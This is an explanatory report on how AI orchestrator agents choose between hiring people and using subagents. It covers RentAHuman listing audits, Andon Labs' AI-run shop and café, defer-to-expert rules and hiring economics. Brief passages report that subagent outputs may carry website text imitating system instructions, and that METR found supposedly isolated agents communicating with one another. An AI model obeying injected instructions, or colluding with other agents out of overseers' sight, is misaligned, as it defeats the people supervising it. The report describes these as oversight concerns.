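Shaikh tested a simple version on two Qwen coding models, one nearly five times the size of the other. For the same cost, handing over partway through an answer worked better than waiting until it was complete to decide. Shaikh also shows that the method depends on accurate estimates of success. A model that is confidently wrong won't escalate, which is how the GPT models failed in HiL-Bench.

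A stronger model also doesn't help when only a person has the missing information. It could correct faulty reasoning about road rules, but it can't work out which dealers the bike firm's owner has already promised to supply. An orchestrator needs to distinguish hard questions from those that depend on something only the client knows, but Shaikh's rule treats both as cases with a low chance of success.

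### Subagents also need watching

Subagents are easy to start but take effort to manage, because each one can start more, and a single request can grow into a large tree of agents. Anthropic's Agent SDK lets developers limit the tree's depth, the number of subagents running at once and the total cost of the job. These limits matter most with Claude Opus 5, which Anthropic says delegates to subagents more readily than earlier models. Claude Code's standard instructions tell Opus 5 not to start subagents unless someone asks it to.

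By default, the main agent also receives only the final message from each subagent, which keeps its own context short but leaves out the searches and failed attempts recorded in the full logs. Claude Code scans that message for text that imitates system instructions, because a subagent may have copied something harmful from a website. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, found in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another. An orchestrator that reads only final messages would probably miss such contact.

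Coordination can also cancel out the benefit of dividing the work. Zhu and Cai cite a 2026 study in which a single agent matched or beat several kinds of multi-agent team on multi-step reasoning questions when both had the same budget of reasoning tokens. Teams may have done better in earlier tests partly because they used more computing power. The study's result may not apply to the bike report, whose tasks need different tools and can run in parallel. Zhu and Cai also describe research by Becker and colleagues, who found that debates among agents can drift from the original problem, often because the agents stop making progress or give one another poor feedback.

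An orchestrator that counts the cost of managing people but overlooks the cost of managing subagents will give people too little work. Suppose the orchestrator in the $100 example overlooked $10 of supervision for the subagent. The lawyer would be the better choice when an undetected mistake cost more than about $107 extra, but the orchestrator would choose the subagent until that extra cost reached about $173.

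## What happens in markets where AI agents can hire people

Several websites now provide the list of workers, the payments and the messaging that an orchestrator needs to hire people, so developers don't have to build them. The best known is RentAHuman, which opened in February 2026 with the idea that AI agents would pay people for jobs in the physical world.

### From a posted task to a payment

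Workers on RentAHuman create a profile with their skills and hourly rate, according to Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are ‘Meatworkers’*. An agent connects through MCP or through an API, an interface that other software can call. According to API Evangelist's *Rentahuman*, the agent can then search the profiles, post a task (which the site calls a bounty), message applicants, book one of them and fund the payment by card or in a cryptocurrency tied to the dollar. The site can also notify the agent's software when something changes, which should let the agent do other work while it waits.

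RentAHuman asks clients to specify the task, the place and the proof they want back. The client picks a worker or lets an agent choose. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the client reviews the proof, approves the work and releases the money. If the bike firm's orchestrator needed to check whether a shop in Aarhus displays a rival's bikes, it could offer $15 for a photograph of the window and pay after looking at the picture.

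This provides much of what the agent frameworks leave out, including prices. An orchestrator with a budget and a connection to the site no longer excludes people by default, at least for the kinds of work offered there, but one without a connection still does.

### Many profiles and few tasks

RentAHuman reported 539,000 workers within two weeks of opening. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) gives a figure of 776,000 in July, and the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles in December 2026, so growth has nearly stopped.

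The site has far fewer separate tasks than its advertised total suggests. Wilkins, in *Jobless Men Keep Going*, reports that it went from a few dozen bounties to a claimed 11,000 in about a week. The way the site counts bounties probably explains the jump. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, found that on 20 February the homepage advertised 12,049 bounties, but the site's public interface returned only 303 listings, which offered 12,049 places between them. A single listing can hire hundreds of people for a task such as following an Instagram page. There were about 1,800 registered workers for every listing, or 45 for every place.

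The typical listing had 29 applications, and the median price was $25 per worker. Of the 37 listings marked as completed, 35 showed no filled places, so that status is poor evidence that anyone did the job. In Ars Technica's *I spent two days gigging at RentAHuman* (2026), the reporter earned nothing.

The company's own income was also small at first. In *RentAHuman*, a profile on the website of the startup investor Y Combinator, founder Alexander Liteplo claims that the company had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly recurring revenue after two weeks, or four cents per user a month.

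Two smaller rivals had almost no listings. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, found one listing on Human Pages and none on GoHireHumans at the end of May. In August, Human Pages had no open listings and GoHireHumans had four. Missing features don't seem to be the reason, since Glama's *mcp-humanpages* describes 36 tools that let an agent search Human Pages by skill, equipment, language, location and hourly rate, and then manage the whole job.

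### What workers have to prove

YeckehZaare audited the "proof burden" in these listings, which is everything a worker must submit, reveal or do so that the client can check that the job is finished. On 31 May YeckehZaare collected 981 listings, all but one from RentAHuman, and kept 779 after removing advertisements, offers of services and posts without a task.

Two people independently checked every listing for 13 possible requirements, and a third settled their disagreements. The most common requirement was written confirmation, which appeared in 58 percent of listings. Almost half required physical action, 31 percent required proof of identity, and 24 percent required the worker to sign in to, verify or post from an account.

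Each listing also received a score from 0 to 5. The most demanding requirement sets the starting point.

| Starting score | What the listing asks for |
|---|---|
| 0 | No proof, or a brief written acknowledgement |
| 1 | A private written account of the work |
| 2 | A photo, screenshot or similar evidence |
| 3 | Video, a public post, account use, or proof of location or spending |
| 4 | Proof of identity, repeated checks, or physical action with certain other proof |

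A listing gains a point if it requires more than one type of evidence, another if it combines physical action with proof or monitoring, and another if it requires public posting or account use. The total cannot exceed 5.

The photograph of the shop window in Aarhus would score 3, with two points for the photo and one for going there. If the orchestrator also required the worker's face in the picture, the starting score would rise to 4 and the second type of evidence would add a point, taking the listing past the maximum.

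YeckehZaare found that 438 listings, or 56.2 percent, scored 4 or 5. YeckehZaare calls these scores "severe", but chose the scale and the threshold without asking workers how burdensome they find such requests. The score also doesn't distinguish between the 154 different combinations of requirements in those listings. Some requirements are part of the job itself, such as a photo when the client wants a picture of a shop window, so the figures can't measure how much extra effort workers spend on proof.

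### Listings with an agent's label

The site's records include a label for each requester. Of the 779 listings, 676 had a human label, 72 had an agent or bot label, and 31 had the label "other".

| | Agent or bot label | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| Requires physical action | 75.0% | 44.7% |
| Asks for photo proof | 56.9% | 35.1% |
| Involves repeated checks | 38.9% | 17.3% |
| Asks for proof of spending | 13.9% | 9.5% |
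| Asks for proof of location | 2.8% | 11.7% |
| Scores 4 or 5 | 58.3% | 55.9% |

The large difference in physical action fits the idea that agents hire people for what software can't do. The overall scores did not clearly differ, so there is no good evidence that agents demand more proof than human clients do.

The labels are weak evidence, because requesters or the platform set them and outsiders can't verify them. In February, 99 of the 303 listings that Mehta and Deshkumar collected came through MCP or the API, and all 99 were labeled human. The route is also inconclusive, since a person can use the API and an agent can use the ordinary website. Liteplo told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that people who run or use agents post most of the listings.

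The 72 listings came from only 20 displayed names, and one name accounted for half of the listings. The same name also appeared on 13 listings with a human label. When that requester is excluded, the difference in repeated checks reverses, to 8.3 percent for agents and 16.6 percent for humans.

Agent-labelled listings required physical action more often than human-labelled ones partly because a larger share of them were for field research. Field research made up 30 of the 72 agent-labelled listings, but only about 8 percent of the human-labelled ones. All 30 required physical action, as did 24 (57 percent) of the other 42 agent-labelled listings.

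YeckehZaare also tested whether a listing required physical action, repeated checks or proof of location. This was true of 75.0 percent of agent-labelled listings and 55.3 percent of human-labelled ones. Within the same category of work, the odds were 3.9 times as high for agent-labelled listings. Leaving out field research cut this to 1.9, with a margin of error that includes no difference. YeckehZaare chose this combined measure after seeing the data and treats the result as a hypothesis to test in a new study.

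The audit also doesn't cover completed work or pay. More than half of the 779 listings were already cancelled, and the public records don't show who did a job, whether the client accepted it or what the worker received.

### Jobs that people did

News reports confirm that some people have been paid. Pérez Colomé describes a worker who was paid $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours in October 2026 with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", though the client was a human artist who wanted to try the site. In Porto, somebody earned €9 for walking in circles in front of the city hall for ten minutes and recording a video, a task whose purpose the listing did not explain.

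Y Combinator's profile of the company mentions more practical uses, such as photographs inside shops, an AI-managed laundromat and recordings of household chores for training robots. The recordings could eventually reduce the need for people by helping machines learn the physical work that agents now have to hire people to do. Experts' corrections have a similar effect in Catalini and colleagues' model.

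Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run real businesses, has created longer jobs. It leased a shop in San Francisco, gave an agent called Luna, built on Anthropic's Claude, $100,000, and told it to make a profit. Luna posted the jobs online and interviewed about 20 candidates by phone. The founders told Good Morning America that they only observed. The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026) reports that Luna made some applicants an offer after a single call of 5 to 15 minutes and rejected computer science students for lacking retail experience.

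Luna had hired three people by the summer, according to Pirate Wires' *the first human fired by ai*. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers and restocking shelves. Andon Labs is their legal employer and guarantees their pay.

The shop also tested an AI as a monitor of people. Luna had written an attendance policy and could easily observe lateness, with security cameras in the shop, yet one employee arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts. For months, Luna gave warnings and arranged extra training but did not apply the policy. It recommended dismissal only after Andon Labs told it to look up the policy and reconsider. People at the company then reviewed the recommendation and carried it out. Co-founder Lukas Petersson thinks a human boss would have acted much sooner. This is one worker in one shop, but it is a counterexample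 to the assumption that an AI manager will quickly drop an unreliable person.

Andon Labs also runs a café in Stockholm. Fortune (2026) reports that each of the company's operations has a lead agent, with subagents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics. When the café needed a barista, the lead agent advertised the job, interviewed applicants and made offers. Subagents did the office work, and the jobs for people were physical ones.

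The baristas also did work that the café's AI agent, Mona, had not assigned. Mona ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove, then suggested using the high-speed oven. Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, recounts that the staff had to point out that the eggs would probably explode. Nobody had hired them to review purchasing decisions, so a count of the tasks Mona assigned would miss this contribution.

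### Presence, identity and thought

These cases suggest that agents buy physical presence more readily than thought. The San Francisco shop is another example, because it had an employee on site but left the decisions to Luna. The Next Web describes two doctors who tried to buy something while Luna was offline. The employee on duty couldn't take their money because no one had authorised it.

Agents also need the legal identity of a person or company. JURIST points out that no legal system recognises an AI agent as a person. Luna couldn't sign a lease or employ anyone, so Andon Labs did both. On RentAHuman, requests for proof of identity and for account use may reflect the same need, since a person can open accounts that an agent can't. But most of those listings were labelled as human, and a client may ask for identification only to check that a real worker did the job. The evidence that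 agents hire people for their legal identity is therefore weaker than the evidence that they hire them for their physical presence.

Demand for intellectual work may look weak partly because researchers have studied RentAHuman, which advertises physical labour. A client who needs someone to read a contract would probably go elsewhere. Even so, about half of RentAHuman's listings required no physical action, and Liteplo mentions security audits and software testing among the skilled jobs.

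Other markets offer knowledge work. Y Combinator also lists Humwork, where an agent that gets stuck can call an engineer, lawyer or designer, supposedly within 30 seconds. If Humwork can do this, it removes most of the wait that made Tendem's experts so much slower than an agent. The launch announcement shows what the founders expect, but it is weak evidence of how often agents call. GetterDone offers writing, design and translation as well as errands. It requires the user to confirm every paid action, so an agent there has to wait for the user's approval before it can hire anyone.

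### Moving the cost of checking

An orchestrator can reduce its cost of verifying people's work by having them do the verification without extra pay. If the trip to the shop in Aarhus takes 20 minutes and pays $15, the worker earns $45 an hour. If the listing also requires a selfie, a video and a second visit the next morning, adding 40 minutes, she earns $15 an hour.

Requiring extra proof from the worker might save the orchestrator the $5 it would spend phoning the shop to confirm. Providing that proof takes her 40 minutes, worth $30 at her original rate. Both would do better if the orchestrator dropped the requirement, paid her $8 less and made the call itself. It would spend $12 in all instead of $15, and she would earn $7 for 20 minutes, or $21 an hour instead of $15. But she doesn't know what the call would cost, and with dozens of applicants for a typical listing, she is in no position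 to bargain.

Shifting the cost in this way makes people look cheaper to the orchestrator than they are. It could therefore lead the orchestrator to hire people more often, but on worse terms, rather than exclude them. An investigator who counted only how many tasks go to people would record this as an improvement.

It might also drive good workers away, although the audit found little sign of that. Listings with higher scores had slightly fewer applications per place, but the link disappeared once YeckehZaare accounted for how long each listing had been public. Less intrusive checking is possible, and a market can protect workers through its payment rules. Glama's *reversecentaur-mcp* describes a service that enforces minimum pay and has escrow terms that favour the worker.

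### Why thin demand doesn't prove exclusion

Hundreds of thousands of profiles and only a few hundred tasks are weaker evidence than they seem that agents avoid hiring people. The number of profiles is a poor measure of how many suitable people an agent would find for a particular job. Profiles are easy to create, and JURIST's writer signed up mainly out of curiosity. Some tasks also require a worker in the right place, since someone in Manila can't photograph a shop in Aarhus.

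The number of tasks is also hard to interpret without knowing how many agents could have posted one. An agent with no connection to the site, or no permission to spend money, can't hire anyone there, regardless of how its model would assign the work. The agent's software would then exclude human workers by default, and the marketplace's data wouldn't show it. Firms may also prefer their own staff or an established freelance site. The cold-start problem applies here too, because the market is less than a year old and clients have had little time to learn which workers are reliable.

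Even a complete count of connected agents wouldn't show whether they hire people as often as they should. Suppose the agents carry out 100,000 tasks in a month and hire people for 100 of them. The marketplace would show the same 100 jobs regardless of how many of the other tasks a person would also have been the better choice for. If there were none, the agents chose perfectly. If there were 4,900, people lost 98 percent of the work they should have had.

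High demand for human workers would be just as ambiguous, because agents could hire thousands of people to take photographs and hold signs while giving the legal research and interviews to subagents. To find out whether agents route work away from people, an investigator would need the agents' internal records of when each one could have hired someone, what it estimated that person would cost and deliver, and which worker it chose. None of these markets publishes such records.

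## Design choices that make people easier for an orchestrator to use

An orchestrator that can hire people still has to find them, brief them, wait for them and check their work. Developers can make each of these steps easier or faster. Researchers have tested a few designs, mostly in simulations or with small groups of people, but many others are only proposals.

### Sending human tasks early

The easiest way to reduce waiting is to start the slowest task first. In the bike report, the phone interviews take two days but need only a list of dealers. If the orchestrator compiles that list first and sends it to the interviewer at once, its subagents can do the rest of the work while she makes her calls.

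Having other work to do also changes when an agent should ask a person for help. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* models an agent that lacks information and can search its files, ask a person, or continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer. In one example, the person is available half the time and the files contain the answer half the time. An agent with nothing else to do should search first and ask only if the search fails, so the person answers in 50 percent of cases. An agent with one other task should ask at once, because the person can answer while it works. The person then answers in 75 percent of cases, even though they are no faster or better informed than before.

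Several agents may need the same person, and then each question delays the others. The researchers designed a scheduling policy that estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated cases, it cost 18 to 31 percent less on average than three simple rules, such as always asking. In their experiment with agents that choose suppliers, the policy cost 11 percent less than a version that ignored the competition for the client's time when the client was rarely available and searching was expensive. It achieved this by asking three questions per set of tasks instead of four, so good scheduling can also mean that agents consult people less. The experiment used only ten sets of tasks, and the savings varied widely across them.

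The software has to let the agent keep working while it waits for a result. Many interfaces require a response to every tool call before the conversation can continue. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (2026) recommends an interim response that the job is under way, followed by a signal when the result arrives. If the connection fails, the software should check whether the first request went through before sending another.

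Models also have to use the waiting time well. *AsyncTool* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 712 jobs, each made up of two or three tasks with delayed tool results. The best model, GPT-4.1, completed 38 percent. A typical mistake was continuing a task before the result it depended on had arrived. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones would probably do much better.

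Many clients can tolerate some delay. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that 66 percent of the deployed agents in its survey could take minutes or longer to respond. In 15 of its 20 case studies, the agent could work in the background, and some processed requests hourly or overnight. A lawyer who answers by morning can contribute to an overnight job, but not to one that must finish within a few minutes.

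Scheduling the human work early can save no more time than the rest of the job takes. If the subagents need fifteen minutes for their share of the bike report, starting the interviews first saves at most fifteen minutes out of two days. Manager Agent Gym's long delays might shrink more, because its jobs contain more work that could run in parallel. As subagents get faster, early scheduling saves less. The orchestrator can work on another client's job in the meantime, but the bike firm still waits two days.

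For the worker, the main risk is cancellation. In the scheduling model, an agent that finds the answer itself can withdraw its question without penalty, but a freelancer who has kept her afternoon free would lose income. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev et al.) proposes contracts that protect both sides, with compensation for cancelled tasks and a right to renegotiate when circumstances change.

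### Describing a person's skills, price and hours

An orchestrator also needs information about who is available and on what terms. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "Human Card" that lists a person's role, time zone, skills, contact channels and current availability. An orchestrator could then search for someone who knows Danish road rules and is free now, instead of needing the developer to name a lawyer in advance.

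The protocol then turns the agent's request into a readable message, such as a Slack post with buttons, and converts the reply into data the agent can use. It has separate formats for asking permission, offering a choice, requesting missing information and sending notifications. The format for requesting information accepts text and files, so it could carry the interviewer's notes. The agent saves its progress and pauses until she sends them.

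The card has no field for a price or for the tasks a person is willing to do, and a person marked "available" may not be willing to do a given task. So an orchestrator couldn't use the card to compare the lawyer with a $3 subagent. Liang and colleagues illustrate the protocol with one simulated case, in which an agent repairing an online service asks an engineer which file to change and whether it may restart the system. The case shows how the messages fit together, but not whether the protocol saves time or leads agents to use people more.

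Tomašev and colleagues' proposed bid format would supply some of the missing terms. Each bid includes an expected cost and duration, a privacy guarantee and an expiry time. The lawyer could offer to deliver the paragraph by noon tomorrow for $24, if she gets a reply by six o'clock tonight. She could turn down work by not bidding, provided the market didn't lower her ranking for it.

In their example, the worker also deposits a tenth of the price. This might discourage careless bids, but a freelancer with several bids open would have money tied up in jobs she might not get. Publishing her availability could also bring her constant requests, so a fair card would let her set working hours, a minimum fee and a maximum number of requests per day. These proposals would let the orchestrator consider her at all, but none of them would help if it used the information badly.

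### The Human Tool experiment

*Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a system that calls on a person much as it calls on software. The agent receives a three-part profile of the person. "Capabilities" covers judgement, creativity and the ability to act in the physical world. "Information" covers expertise, private knowledge and preferences. "Authority" covers the decisions the person must make and the information they agree to share. The agent splits the job into steps, assigns each one to itself or the person, and asks for help when a step needs something from the profile.

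Thirty-two people took part, half in travel planning and half in story writing. A day before the tasks, they answered a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and how much they would leave to an AI. Each person then completed two similar 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary assistant that left the person to lead the work. The researchers varied the order. Both systems used GPT-4o and the same interface. One travel task was to plan a three-day trip for four people with a budget of $3,700 and food preferences.

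| Measure | Human Tool | Ordinary assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of travel plans | 86.7% | 72.7% |
| Story score from a language model | 68.4 | 58.6 |
| Story comparisons won, according to human raters | 61% | 37% |
| Mental effort in story writing | 70.6 | 87.9 |
| Usability score in travel planning | 70.9 | 58.2 |
| Usability score in story writing | 79.8 | 60.2 |

All of these differences were statistically significant. Mental effort was also lower in travel planning, but that difference could be due to chance. Participants said they had to do more managing with the ordinary assistant, such as rewriting prompts and checking progress. Human Tool mostly asked them for preferences and choices when it needed them.

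Tang and colleagues describe the ability to call on the person as the only difference between the systems, but in Human Tool that ability comes with a profile, instructions for splitting up the task, and guidelines on tone and encouragement. Any of these could have improved the results. The experiment also didn't test the AI working alone, so it can't show how much the people contributed.

The agent called on its own user, who was already at the keyboard. It didn't have to find anyone, agree on a fee or wait overnight, and it had no subagent to choose instead. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an AI can organise a person's contributions in a way they like, but weak evidence that an orchestrator would hire more people.

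Some participants felt "carried along" by the system's strong guidance, and Tang and colleagues suggest adding points where the person can take back control. A hired worker would also be concerned that the more private knowledge she puts in her profile, the less an orchestrator may need to pay her for.

### Learning when to hand over a case

Learning to defer is a method for deciding which cases a person should handle. Developers train a model to recognise when its answer is likely to be wrong and an expert's is likely to be better. *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026) gives the basic rule, which is to consult an expert (a person or another model) when the expected reduction in error is worth more than the fee.

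Suppose the bike firm has 100 legal questions a week. A wrong answer costs it $100, and a lawyer who is always right costs $25 per question. The subagent can estimate its own accuracy.

| Questions per week | Subagent's accuracy | Expected loss if it answers |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | $50 |
| 20 | 60% | $40 |
| 20 | 70% | $30 |
| 20 | 80% | $20 |
| 20 | 95% | $5 |

The lawyer should get every question with an expected loss above $25, which is 60 of the 100. At a cost of $35 she should get 40, at $45 she should get 20, and above $50 she should get none. So a modest change in overhead can move a fifth of the work at once.

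A limit on her workload also reduces her share. If she can take only 35 questions a week, she should get all 20 from the hardest group and 15 from the next. She might get the same share with no limit and a cost of $40. Such limits can be in her interest because tired and overworked experts make mistakes, as *No Need for Learning to Defer?* (2025) points out.

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) adds a queue. In its main experiments, one question arrives each round, and the experts have a 35 percent chance of finishing one. If a mistake costs $100, a review costs $25 and each waiting question costs $3 per round, the expected wait adds about $5.60 to the cost of using an expert, even when the queue is empty. The AI should then hand over only questions it has less than about a 69 percent chance of getting right. In the bike firm's case, the 70 percent group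 no longer qualifies, and the lawyer's share falls from 60 questions to at most 40. She finishes only about 35 per 100 rounds, so she still can't complete them all.

The threshold falls further as the queue grows. For the last question of the week, it is about 61 percent with one question already waiting, 52 percent with two and 44 percent with three. With three waiting, the subagent should answer even the hardest group itself. The thresholds can be lower still when more questions are to come, because each question in the queue may delay later ones. If a second lawyer doubled the rate at which the firm got answers, the threshold for an empty queue would rise to about 74 percent, and the 70 percent group would again be worth sending to a lawyer. Adding people can therefore increase the share of work worth sending to them.

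In practice, a system has no measure of its own accuracy at first and must estimate it from the expert's answers. When it accepts the AI's answer, it gets no data on whether that answer was right. A few early successes can therefore make it stop sending cases to the expert, which cuts off the evidence that would correct the mistake. Saketos and colleagues avoid this by having the system use a lower estimate of the AI's accuracy than the results so far suggest until the expert has reviewed enough cases, which sends more work to people early on.

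Tests of the method used small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions. On the medical questions, the AI's confidence was a poor guide to its accuracy. Even when the larger model gave the same answer in all 20 attempts, it was right only 79 percent of the time. A system that treated agreement between attempts as accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable loss as the best learning system. That error would be biased exclusion, because people would lose cases they should have had. The tests used the datasets' answer keys in place of human experts, so they did not account for expert fatigue or mistakes.

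Training a model to defer to experts also requires their answers, which cost money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) presents a method that needs far fewer of them. This makes training more affordable for a small firm, but it also means less paid work for the experts.

### Trial tasks

Any system that learns from results has to choose between using the best option it knows and trying others that might be better (exploration). Exploration matters because an orchestrator that underrates a lawyer will stop hiring her and may never discover its mistake, whereas one that overrates her will keep hiring her and find out.

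Language models tend to explore too little, as they did in the hiring game. In *Do Multi-Agent LLMs Explore Each Other?* (2026), agents delegated work to one of two other agents in each of 50 rounds. Most settled on one within the first few rounds and stayed with it, and in many runs it was the worse one. *Rigidity in LLM Bandits with Implications for Human-AI Dyads* (2026) found that models seldom re-check an option they have rejected. None of the options was a person, but the same habit would hurt anyone whose first job went badly.

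Building exploration into the software is therefore safer than leaving it to the model. A standard method, UCB (upper confidence bound), adds a bonus to each worker's success rate. The bonus is large for workers with few past tasks and shrinks as they do more. In the 50-round experiment, UCB mostly chose the better agent but occasionally tried the other.

Paid trial tasks do the same for newcomers. In the earlier example, where half of the new lawyers are right 95 percent of the time and half 65 percent, a newcomer is worth $7 less per question than the subagent. If she gets the first question right, the chance that she is one of the good lawyers rises from 50 to 59 percent. After three correct answers it is 76 percent, and she becomes the better choice. Three trials cost the firm an average of $21 more than using the subagent. About 86 percent of the good lawyers would get all three questions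 right, as would 27 percent of the weak ones.

This assumes that the orchestrator can tell whether her answers are right. It could use questions with known answers, but the firm would then pay $30 for three answers it didn't need. Either way, the firm has to pay for the trials, because if they were free, orchestrators could send newcomers endless "trial" questions and never hire them.

In an untested proposal, Tomašev and colleagues suggest that orchestrators occasionally give people tasks that would otherwise go to AI, so that people keep their skills. Junior workers would get tasks slightly beyond their current ability, with AI help that gradually decreases. The orchestrator could also use these tasks to learn how well each person works.

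### Records that workers can take with them

A lawyer who has proved herself to one client shouldn't have to do so again for the next. Pallais's experiment showed that public ratings can help new workers get hired, but those ratings stayed within one marketplace. Tomašev and colleagues propose portable records of signed client statements, each confirming that a worker completed a particular task to a particular standard. An orchestrator that needs a lawyer for vehicle regulation could then look for good results in that field and ignore a candidate's record in contract law.

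People could abuse permanent records of workers' performance. A worker might accept only easy jobs to keep a perfect score, or a client might report a failure that never happened. Recording the difficulty of each task would help with the first problem, and independent arbitration would help with the second. A permanent record could also harm honest workers, because one unfair review could be visible on every platform they use.

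Portable records would make clients even less willing to pay for trials. A marketplace could solve this by paying for the trials itself and recovering the money through its fees.

Limited permissions could also make it less risky to give work to a stranger. In Tomašev and colleagues' proposal, workers with little reputation have spending limits and closer oversight, which loosen as trust grows. Access to sensitive systems lasts only as long as the task. A worker who passes part of a task to someone else can pass on only the access that part requires. The bike firm's new interviewer, for example, could see the list of dealers but not their sales contracts. But if these limits loosen too slowly, newcomers could remain stuck with small jobs.

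### Checking results instead of watching people

Constant monitoring by an orchestrator may be unnecessary and would probably make an interviewer's job worse. Tomašev and colleagues cite research that links software management of drivers and warehouse workers to stress, health risks and lower job quality. They recommend following work as it happens only when a task is long, critical or dependent on how the worker does it, and otherwise checking the finished result. They also want both sides to agree on the monitoring before work starts.

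Checking a random sample of results is cheaper than checking them all. Suppose the interviewer phones 20 dealers, and confirming each set of notes costs $3. Checking all 20 costs $60, while checking four at random costs $12. If she invented five of the interviews, a sample of four would include at least one of them 72 percent of the time. If only one set of notes is wrong, the sample has a 20 percent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore good at detecting repeated bad work, but not single mistakes. The orchestrator should check every claim that could lead to a recall and sample the rest.

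The client should pay for these checks instead of making workers supply the proof, as many RentAHuman listings do. If the orchestrator phones four dealers itself, the interviewer has no extra work, although she may have to wait for her fee until it has finished. Tomašev and colleagues propose that a third party hold the fee and release it unless the client objects within a fixed period. A client who objects would have to put down a deposit, and a panel would settle the dispute. They don't test this system, and nobody appears to have compared random samples with constant monitoring for people hired by agents.

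### Work that is easy to check

AI can also help people present their work so that an orchestrator can check it quickly. The interviewer could use software that transcribes her calls and links each price in her notes to the moment the dealer mentioned it. The lawyer could use a tool that attaches the relevant provision to each statement about Danish road rules. A subagent could then confirm that each provision supports her statement, though it would still be hard to judge whether she had missed a relevant provision.

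*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) uses a format of this kind. A default judgment is a court's ruling against someone who hasn't responded to a lawsuit. Participants reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case, and marked every legal requirement as satisfied or not satisfied. Because each requirement has its own answer, a checker can find the exact point of disagreement without reconsidering the whole case. The experiment compared people with and without an AI assistant that flagged possible problems, so it doesn't measure how much time the format would save a checker.

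It also shows a danger of forms. When participants ran out of time, the website marked the remaining requirements as satisfied. An orchestrator that did the same would treat an unfinished review as approval. A better form would offer "not checked" as a separate answer and leave room for information it didn't ask for, such as a dealer's remark that a rival is about to leave Denmark.

AI help can also reduce the value of using a person. If the lawyer's tool and the orchestrator run on the same model, both may overlook the same rule. If the tool drafts the whole paragraph and she only accepts it, her role is reduced to approving the tool's work. Using the format also takes time. Ten extra minutes at $60 an hour cost her $10, but if they save the orchestrator $15 in checking, it can pay her the $10 and still save $5.

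### If people are worse at the task

Designs that only make people easier or less expensive to use can't make up for worse work. In the $100 example, suppose the lawyer were right 75 percent of the time instead of 95. Even if she cost nothing, her work would be worth $75, compared with $77 for the subagent's, and mistakes that caused further losses would widen the gap. Earlier scheduling, a better description or an easier format wouldn't change the decision. Trial tasks and random samples would confirm that the orchestrator was right not to hire her.

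Tang and colleagues cite a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and others, which found that combining people and AI tends to improve results where people are better at the task and often worsens them where AI is better. Human Tool is based on the hope that results get worse because people are asked to do the wrong parts of the task. A traveller may be worse than an AI at building an itinerary but still be the only one who knows which flights she would refuse. A design that asks her only for that knowledge can succeed even if she is a poor planner.

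Learning to defer can also route work to a person who is worse on average. The subagent in the weekly example answers 71 percent of all questions correctly. A lawyer who is right 70 percent of the time on every kind of question is slightly worse overall, but 20 percentage points better on the hardest 20 questions. Her help with each of those is worth $20, so the orchestrator should send them to her if she costs less than that, but would send her nothing at the original cost of $25.

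People who are given more of the work aren't always more skilled. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity in Matching Tasks* (2025) studied a system that learns how many decisions to leave to people. The system left slightly more decisions to the weakest group of participants than to the middle group. The weakest participants did about equally badly across most of the range of workloads, so giving them fewer decisions didn't reliably improve results.

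## Goals, liability and labour rules that change the choice

Even an orchestrator that can easily find, brief and pay people may give them no work if its owner's goal doesn't call for it. Laws also affect the choice. Some create work for people by requiring a person's signature, while others impose taxes and duties on using people but not on using subagents.

### What the owner asks for

In the formal model by Masters and colleagues, the Manager Agent's reward depends on how the client weights cost, speed and quality. The agent may not know all of these weights, and they can change during the job. The client can also set hard constraints, which the agent must always satisfy, and soft constraints, which it is penalised for breaking.

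A vague goal can therefore lead an orchestrator to give people less work. In the $100 example, if an undetected mistake costs an extra $300, the lawyer's paragraph is worth $36 and the subagent's $17. Suppose the owner writes only "keep costs down", and the orchestrator has accurate data on both workers but misjudges what the owner wants, counting correct answers and mistakes at half their real value. It then values the subagent's paragraph at $7 and the lawyer's at −$4, and chooses the subagent.

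A precise goal can also move work toward or away from human contributors. Suppose the bike firm needs 100 legal paragraphs a year. An undetected mistake causes no extra loss in 60 of them, an extra $100 in 30, and an extra $300 in 10. The firm can also use a junior lawyer, who costs as much as the experienced one but is right only 85 percent of the time.

| Owner's goal | Paragraphs written by people | Net value to the firm |
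|---|---|---|
| Lowest cost | 0 | $6,500 |
| Highest value after all costs | 10 | $6,690 |
| The same, with work shared between two equally good lawyers | 10 | $6,690 |
| The same, with 10 low-risk paragraphs for the junior | 20 | $6,330 |
| The same, with at least 30 percent for people | 30 | $6,470 |

Overriding the cheapest allocation recovers its cost in the 10 riskiest paragraphs. Fairness between the two lawyers adds no cost here, but it doesn't give people more of the work. Training the junior costs $36 per paragraph. The minimum share costs only $11 for each extra paragraph, because the orchestrator can meet it by giving the lawyer tasks on which the lawyer is nearly as good a choice as the subagent.

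A soft constraint is harder to set. If the owner gives the orchestrator a $10 bonus for each paragraph a person writes, people still write 10 paragraphs. A $15 bonus raises that to 40, and a $30 bonus raises it to 100.

The effect of a rule requiring human work also depends on what the rule measures. When the lawyer writes 10 of the 100 paragraphs, she accounts for 62 percent of the spending, so a rule that half the budget must go to people would have no effect. The orchestrator decides how to split the job, so it could easily satisfy a rule based on the number of tasks by giving people trivial ones, such as confirming that a file opens.

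### Who pays for a human share

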